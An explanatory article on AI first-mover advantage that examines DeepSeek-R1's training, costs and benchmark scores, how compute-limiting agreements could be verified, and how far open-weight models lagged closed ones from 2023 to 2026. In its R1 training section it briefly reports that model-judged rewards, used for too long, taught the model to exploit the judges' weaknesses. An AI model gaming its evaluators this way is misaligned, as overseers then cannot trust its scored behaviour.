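# Fast catch-up in AI as evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage

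## The claim that an AI lead is decisive, and what it asks of inspectors

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of reaching a capability before anyone else. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the movers are usually states, above all the United States and China, competing to lead at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Some governments and writers expect that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a permanent advantage over its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find this expectation in American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The government's more recent AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

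Several cases of fast catch-up seem to count against the claim that an AI lead is decisive. The most famous is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that roughly matched an American model only a few months old. If followers keep closing the gap that quickly, being first looks less valuable, and a state might sign an agreement limiting AI without insisting that inspectors catch every violation. Whether that follows depends on what "decisive" means.

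### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority great enough to achieve "complete world domination". A smaller advantage is enough to worry a rival. For an agreement between states, a lead is decisive if it is large enough, and usable soon enough, for its holder to stop rivals from catching up or resisting.

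Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a timescale for this idea in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap does in war. An American-led coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more.

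The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up technological progress. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress, which is about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A three-month lead equals only two and a half years, and military rivals often differ by that much without either collapsing. For a three-month lead to equal twenty years, progress would have to run at eighty times the normal pace. Aschenbrenner writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He adds that the first superhuman systems could perhaps shut down a rival's military by hacking, even before those systems were widely deployed. Unlike a laboratory with such a lead, the 1991 coalition had already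 built its weapons and trained people to use them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two advantages a state could gain from AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence as well, for instance by revealing where a rival's nuclear submarines are, and would leave other states subject to the winner's will. They also see automated AI research as the way to reach a monopoly. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace. Even if this sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the first mover's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely.

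Yet Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against racing for a decisive lead in AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or by strikes on data centres. The project would be large enough for satellites to spot easily.

### Having a lead, keeping it, using it

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, break the argument into steps, in which automated research makes the lead insurmountable, the lead produces overwhelming military superiority, and its holder uses this superiority to stop all other AI programmes. Public debate tends to merge these steps, so people treat news about who is ahead as news about who will win. It helps to separate three claims: that a lead exists, that it lasts, and that its holder can use it before rivals catch up.

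Whether a lead exists is mostly a question of measurement. The usual measure is lag, the time between a leader and a follower reaching the same tested level of capability. Estimates of lag are only as reliable as the tests behind them. They also tend to compare released models, and a developer may have a stronger one it has not released.

Whether an AI lead lasts depends on how strongly it reinforces itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading economy and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods, models or abilities to others, narrows the gaps. Other forces widen them: better AI has more uses, use yields experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so Sytsma ran thousands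 of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. Early leads faded in some simulations, but in others even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can rely on it, so the results are a better guide to what could happen than to how likely it is.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that gradual progress could produce a decisive lead, but he later added a note saying the argument contained a big mistake. The simulations therefore support that possibility better, and they make any single case harder to interpret. An essay on the RAND report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, suggests that DeepSeek's success could mean either that the race tends toward balance or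 that something temporarily blocked one pathway to dominance. A follower can match the leader's model quality while falling further behind in chips and deployment, which a comparison of test scores would not show.

Using a lead is harder than having one. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which he judges to be failures even though the United States was stronger by every measure. These wars are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because changing another country's government requires some cooperation from its people, whereas wrecking its data centres or nuclear forces does not. Using a lead also takes political will, and Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so.

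So a lead might last for decades without ever being usable, because the follower keeps enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A lead on course to close in eight months might still prove decisive if its holder does something irreversible in the third month. Catch-up is direct evidence about how long leads last, but much weaker evidence about whether the leader can use them, because followers catch up only where the leader has not stopped them. A rival that the leader had disabled would never be recorded as a fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader and usually at lower cost.

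### What a training run takes

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training. The model predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and a procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then usually train the model further on tasks where they can grade its answers. Each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic, and the total number of operations in a training run is called its "compute".

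If a run takes 10^26 operations and one AI chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to finish it. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws a little over a kilowatt, including cooling, so the site would use roughly as much electricity as 32,000 American homes. The chips also need very fast connections because they constantly exchange results.

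Many proposals for limiting AI would limit compute because it is bulky. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, while advanced chips are countable objects that sit in large data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of these chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter than the bargain Daley (2026) considers in *Proving the Negative*, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Under either proposal, inspectors would first have to find the chips. MIRI, an institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, describes two ways to do this in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods: visiting data centres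 and counting the chips, or fitting chips with hardware that confirms their location.

It is harder to confirm that nobody is using those chips for a large training run, since most of the chips that run finished models can also train new ones. Operators could log what their chips do, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the logged work on machines that both sides trust. Meters on power and network traffic could pick out patterns typical of training without exposing the code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Experts disagree about building the checks into the hardware itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for a system ready for production at scale, to impossible.

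States care about capability, and compute is also only a proxy for it. In the example above, a cheat with 3,000 hidden chips would need more than two and a half years to finish the run, which leaves plenty of time for information to leak. If better algorithms achieved the same result with a tenth of the compute, the run would take about three months. MIRI also warns that a cheat could spread runs across many small data centres. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to detect.

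### How much cheating an agreement can miss

A covert training run is one that a party to an agreement hides from the others. It may be petty cheating or part of a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limits that aims to gain an advantage before others can respond. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point after which a response comes too late. The other parties must notice the run, agree on what it is and act on it within that window. Inspectors supply "information, not a warning", in Daley's words, if they discover a run only after the cheating party has trained and copied the model.

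Verification is adequate if it reveals the violations that matter in time to respond, even if it misses others. Governments argued over this standard for decades in nuclear arms control, and technical evidence alone never settled it. An AI agreement would need its own standard for how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability, and how soon.

How reliably a state needs inspectors to detect secret training runs depends largely on whether it believes an AI lead is decisive. Suppose that a single hidden run could settle the contest. If inspectors catch 95% of such runs, any given attempt still has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in permanent defeat for the other side, so a cautious state will want every run detected. Aschenbrenner concludes in *Situational Awareness* that no treaty would hold under these conditions. He contrasts AI with the arms control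 of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and a secret crash programme to build more would not have overturned the balance. He argues that if a lead of months in AI is decisive, a crash programme would overturn the balance, and the temptation to start one would be too great. Hendrycks and colleagues are nearly as pessimistic about a moratorium without verification, which they call toothless because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

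If leads fade harmlessly, a hidden training run gives its owner some months of better software, and inspectors who find it late, or miss small runs altogether, may still be doing enough. This possibility fits what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will automate much of what people do without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others.

The same beliefs affect who would sign an agreement. On Daley's account, an exchange of warnings appeals to both sides when neither expects a small lead to grow into a lasting monopoly. A leader that does expect one has little reason to admit inspectors, and belief in decisive leads also raises the standard those inspectors have to meet.

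How much a case of fast catch-up should weaken the belief that an AI lead is decisive depends partly on whether the leader had only a higher test score or the power to do something its rivals could not prevent. It also depends on how soon others matched the leader, counting from the day it first had the capability, not the day it announced it. How they caught up matters too, because a more secretive leader could shut some of the routes open to followers, who can do their own research, read published methods, download a model, train on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's work. Finally, it matters how long the interval was and whether the leader could have used it to disable a rival or secure a position that later catch-up would not undo.

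## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning model", which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's full o1 model on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, whereas OpenAI's model was closed and outsiders could use it only through the company's own service.

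The lag could be longer or shorter than 130 days, depending on the dates compared. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, gives scores for o1-preview, which customers could use that day, and for o1, which the company was still preparing for release. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems and o1 solved 74.4%. R1 solved 79.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, only five weeks before R1 came out. But OpenAI had a model nearly as good as R1 at mathematics by September at the latest, and it has not said when it first had one.

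DeepSeek, too, had some form of its model before releasing it in January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, describes using an R1-series model to improve the reasoning of another model, V3.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI had disclosed the general idea behind o1 but not the detailed method. It said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve the model's chains of thought, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and more computing time per answer. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version.

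DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because a routing step sends the token to a few specialised parts of the network. This design, called a "mixture of experts", greatly reduces the computation needed.

The researchers then gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran a set of tests. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. A training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the other 15:

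advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. GRPO also needs less compute than the standard method, which trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards.

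After 10,400 rounds of this training, with 32 questions in each, the model's score on the AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it no human-written examples of reasoning during this stage. As training went on, its answers grew longer and it checked its own work more often.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese and English, and did poorly on tasks outside mathematics, science and code. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

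1. The researchers fine-tuned V3-Base, meaning that they trained it further, on a few thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero had written the originals, which human annotators and V3 then made readable.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They used the resulting model to answer a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
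4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Other models judged these qualities, and the researchers used those judgements only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use taught the model to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

These four stages added little in mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9%. A single automated stage on top of a strong base model had therefore already produced most of the mathematical ability that made R1 famous. The four stages helped more with programming contests, and most with ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges open-ended answers, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

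### R1's scores beside o1's

Guo and colleagues give these results for R1 and the December version of o1:

| Test | Subject | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent coding problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
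| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts 11 results that DeepSeek quotes for both R1 and OpenAI's o1, with o1 ahead on six. Epoch's analyst expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish scores that favor their own models. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may have tested under different conditions.

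The widest gap is on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. R1 had caught up in the skills that reinforcement learning on checkable problems improves, such as mathematics, but it remained well behind in general knowledge, which comes mostly from the base model. Comparing the two models on mathematics alone would have missed this gap.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

News reports contrasted a training cost of about $6 million with the billions American companies were spending on AI. The figure comes from the V3 report and covers only V3. DeepSeek calculated $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went into the main training run, which used 2,048 chips for just under two months.

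DeepSeek notes in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which DeepSeek owned. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compare citing it as the total cost to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product.

The figure is plausible for the final run alone. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed, so the reported hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million hours. Both checks rely on the amount of training text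 DeepSeek reported, which outsiders cannot confirm from the published weights.

DeepSeek did not disclose the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 until 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts it at $294,000. At the same assumed price, that pays for 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing fine-tuning examples and 41,000 for training R1. The two training phases used 512 chips for less than 12 days in total. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million in January, and Patel and colleagues had suspected DeepSeek of withholding the number because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. The disclosed figure is lower than either suggested, though it too excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older chips.

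Going from V3 to R1 thus cost about 5% as much as the final training of V3. Catching up on reasoning was cheap once a company had a good base model and knew what to do with it, but getting to that point was expensive.

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. Patel and colleagues estimate that by January 2025 the two companies shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Hopper chips, and that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. If the estimate is right, V3's final training run used about 4% of those Hopper chips and R1's about 1%. The rest were available for experiments, running finished models and High-Flyer's trading.

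The gap also narrows when both sides are measured in the same way. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost his company a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By his figures, that is perhaps five times the cost of training V3, far less than a thousand times. Prices differed more, with OpenAI charging $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charging about $2.20 for R1. Epoch AI attributes most of this price difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

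An agreement that limits training runs would probably count operations rather than dollars. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added little compute. If both estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1 with about a tenth of the compute, and a rule requiring states to declare every run above 10^25 operations would have covered o1 but not R1.

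### Knowing that it can be done

Part of this saving came from general progress, because training methods improve every year and DeepSeek trained its base model later. Another part may have come from knowing that OpenAI had succeeded. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister after he showed in 1954 that a mile could be run in under four minutes. When one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others learn that the goal is achievable and put more effort into it.

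A leader pays for its failed experiments as well as its successful ones. Suppose there are five promising ideas, each costs $20 million to test, and only one works. A leader that tests them in random order will need three attempts and spend $60 million on average. A follower that knows which idea worked spends $20 million and finishes sooner. It also has a reason to keep trying if its first attempt fails, when a leader might have concluded that the idea was bad.

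OpenAI's announcement supplied much of this information. Rivals learned from it that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale and that its benefits had not yet levelled off. It also gave them scores to aim for.

It is hard to tell how much this helped DeepSeek, which had already invented GRPO in earlier work on mathematics and tested the main features of V3's design in V2. Other developers were also close behind OpenAI. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month before R1, according to Patel and colleagues. Yasir Atalan's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by CSIS, reports that three more Chinese laboratories claimed to match o1 at about the same time. They may all have followed OpenAI's example, or the field may have been advanced enough for several groups to find the idea independently. If they found it independently,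 OpenAI's lead would have been fairly short even if it had kept quiet.

A second example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Epoch AI writes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. This is good evidence that a follower doesn't need the leader's code or budget. But people remember fast reproductions and hear little about those that failed or took years, so two successes are a poor guide to the usual delay.

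Epoch AI doubts that such hints can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a follower that learned the whole recipe on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they know what the leaders achieved but still have to work out how. DeepSeek was quick partly because it had its own strong base model by December and needed less than two weeks of computing to add reasoning.

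This kind of help also depends on the leader making its success known. OpenAI had reason to advertise its success because it had a product to sell. A government trying to break out of an agreement in secret would publish no scores, so its rivals would have to learn of its success through spies or make the same discovery themselves. The four months between o1-preview and R1 show how fast a well-prepared follower can move after an announcement, but they are a poor estimate of how long a secret lead would last.

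### How markets and Washington reacted

On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value that day, and its shares rose by about 9% the next, according to Charles Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. The fall reflected expectations about demand for chips, so it is weak evidence of how long an AI lead lasts. Those expectations may also have been mistaken, since cheaper training can encourage companies to train more and larger models. Amodei called the fall "baffling".

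The political response was calmer. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" but also a positive development, because American companies might get the same results for less money. The House of Representatives barred congressional offices from using DeepSeek for official work. The administration was considering tighter limits on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

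NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the tests that the US government published in September 2025. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates". The American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which came out months after R1, so the result is consistent with the near-tie in January, but it shows that DeepSeek failed to keep level with the frontier. DeepSeek was still gaining users, as downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

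### What R1 implied about the American lead

In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) quotes Michael Horowitz, a specialist in military technology and a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz argued that DeepSeek's ability to build on existing models showed that first-mover advantages "for this generation of AI models may be limited". He meant that DeepSeek could build on both open models and the outputs of closed ones such as OpenAI's, though DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. He still thought that American companies were ahead, and he saw export controls as a way to gain time.

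Amodei thought people had misread the event. He considered V3 the real innovation, and thought even V3 was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he allowed another factor of two because V3 was somewhat weaker than the best American models, so a model about eight times cheaper than American ones developed a year earlier would be normal. He judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He thought the new element was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings.

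Amodei considered R1 less impressive than V3. He argued that developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, so any company with a strong base model could make large gains for a small sum. He called this a temporary "crossover point" that would pass once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on the reasoning stage. The cost that DeepSeek later disclosed fits well with his claim that a small sum was enough. But his factors of four and two are guesses, and he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

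He also argued that R1 strengthened the case for export controls on chips. He wrote that when training becomes more efficient, companies use the savings to build better models and keep spending more. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and he thought a million would be much harder to smuggle than the tens of thousands DeepSeek had. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might hold a lead that became lasting once AI systems helped build their successors.

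Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. V3 offers some evidence of that pressure. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 American rules, giving it the same computing speed as its best chip but slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce and hide the delays in moving data between chips. This shows that they adapted to the limits, not that they got further than they would have with better hardware. R1 was also a weak test of the controls, because the United States did not ban sales of the H800 to China until October 2023. According to Mok, DeepSeek named lack of compute as its main constraint.

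Patel and colleagues raise a different objection. They agree that R1 performed comparably to o1, but OpenAI had by then shared results for o3, a newer, unreleased model that they describe as significantly more capable than either. Comparing released models therefore understated the American lead, by an amount that outsiders could not measure.

Horowitz and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, poorer developers will soon afford what the leader has today, and the benefit of having it first will be brief. But the leader can use the same savings to build something better, so a follower may keep matching the leader's earlier models without ever catching up. R1 is good evidence that the abilities of a released model spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that followers can match the leader's best work.

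R1 is also weak evidence about decisive advantage. OpenAI's model could solve competition mathematics, but this gave OpenAI no way to stop DeepSeek from training its own, and OpenAI was not trying to stop it by force. The argument that a lead of months could be decisive concerns later systems that could automate AI research or disable a rival's defences. R1 is, however, a counterexample to the broader claim that any lead at the frontier will grow until nobody can catch up.

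One case cannot show how long leads usually last, and DeepSeek-R1 came at an unusually favourable time for followers. Amodei expected catching up on reasoning to become harder as the leaders spent more on it, and so did Patel and colleagues. If they were right, followers' lag should have grown after January 2025.

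## How far open-weight models have trailed closed ones, 2023 to 2026

If Amodei and Patel were right that catching up would become harder after R1, the lag between open-weight and closed models should have grown since January 2025. Several groups that have tracked the lag disagree about its length and even about whether it is growing or shrinking. Their estimates for 2026 run from about six weeks to about ten months. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests they use and how they decide when one model has caught up with another.

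Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models, according to Epoch AI.

### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within NIST, ran its own tests and concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

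CAISI combines its results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Given a table of which students answered which exam questions correctly, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

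probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 has odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead of V4, has odds of about 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance.

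To convert scores into months, CAISI plotted the abilities of 35 models against their release dates and fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese ones. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead. These are some of the results behind V4's score:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
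| SWE-Bench Verified | Faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 matched the other two models in mathematics, where all three scored near the maximum, but was far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick tests after seeing where V4 did badly.

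V4's scores on two public indexes show the same split. On Epoch AI's index, V4 scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150, which agrees with CAISI. Using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) pairs V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is only 2.2 months older. That agrees with DeepSeek.

### Epoch AI's index and its rule for catching up

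According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. It uses item response theory to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it reported a slightly larger average gap of four months and 8 points since January of that year.

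The gap in points and the gap in months ought to match. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, so 8 points should take

8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or about seven months.

That is nearly twice the reported lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Because index scores have a margin of error, Epoch AI redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably worse can count as equal. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is within the margin of error, because the true gap could be as small as 7 points, which converts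 to six months.

For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had moved the frontier past that score, to 153.1, on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind. But the two models' margins of error overlap. If K2.6 counts as equal to Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released its next frontier model, and falls to 4.3 months.

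A stricter rule for counting models as equal also lengthens the measured lag between countries. Epoch AI required American and Chinese models to be within one point of each other, and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The rule explains only part of the difference from the three-month figure for open models, because Meta's Llama models are open-weight but American. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was statistically level with the best closed model until OpenAI's first reasoning models came out that September, so open models had no lag for those few weeks even though Chinese models still trailed.

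### Public and private tests

Developers may include a public test's questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose, or train on close imitations until the score rises. A private test is harder to prepare for, so comparing scores on the two kinds gives a rough idea of how much public tests overstate open models' abilities.

In spring 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The lag here is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model matching it. By this measure, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks, as Amodei and Patel had predicted.

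CAISI saw the same pattern in a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. It found that the model scored half a point below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge on which most strong models score almost 90%, and slightly above GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. But on a set of practical hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40%, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

Private tests also have faults, some of which exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed laboratories have also had access to some private questions. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Few benchmarks test every model, so someone has to judge whether an untested open model would have reached a given score earlier.

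These faults probably do not explain the whole difference. CAISI itself ran V4 on cloud servers, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up, and still found a lag of eight months. The longer lag also appears outside the tests CAISI chose. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking.

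Small percentage gaps are even less informative. Under a headline about "near parity", Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. A percentage gap does not correspond to a fixed amount of time. In CAISI's results for V4, the scores of the three models in the table spanned one point on competition mathematics and 34 points on PortBench. As models approach a test's maximum score, their scores converge even if the gap in their abilities does not shrink.

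### Matching the first model of an era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models are catching up faster, which seems to contradict the private tests. It divides the period since 2022 into three eras, focused first on making models larger, then on reasoning, and then on agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. On benchmarks typical of each era, the time open models took to match the first closed model has roughly halved with each era. Patel, a co-author, had earlier predicted the opposite.

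The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024. On these benchmarks the original R1 fell 12 points short, and open models caught up only when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

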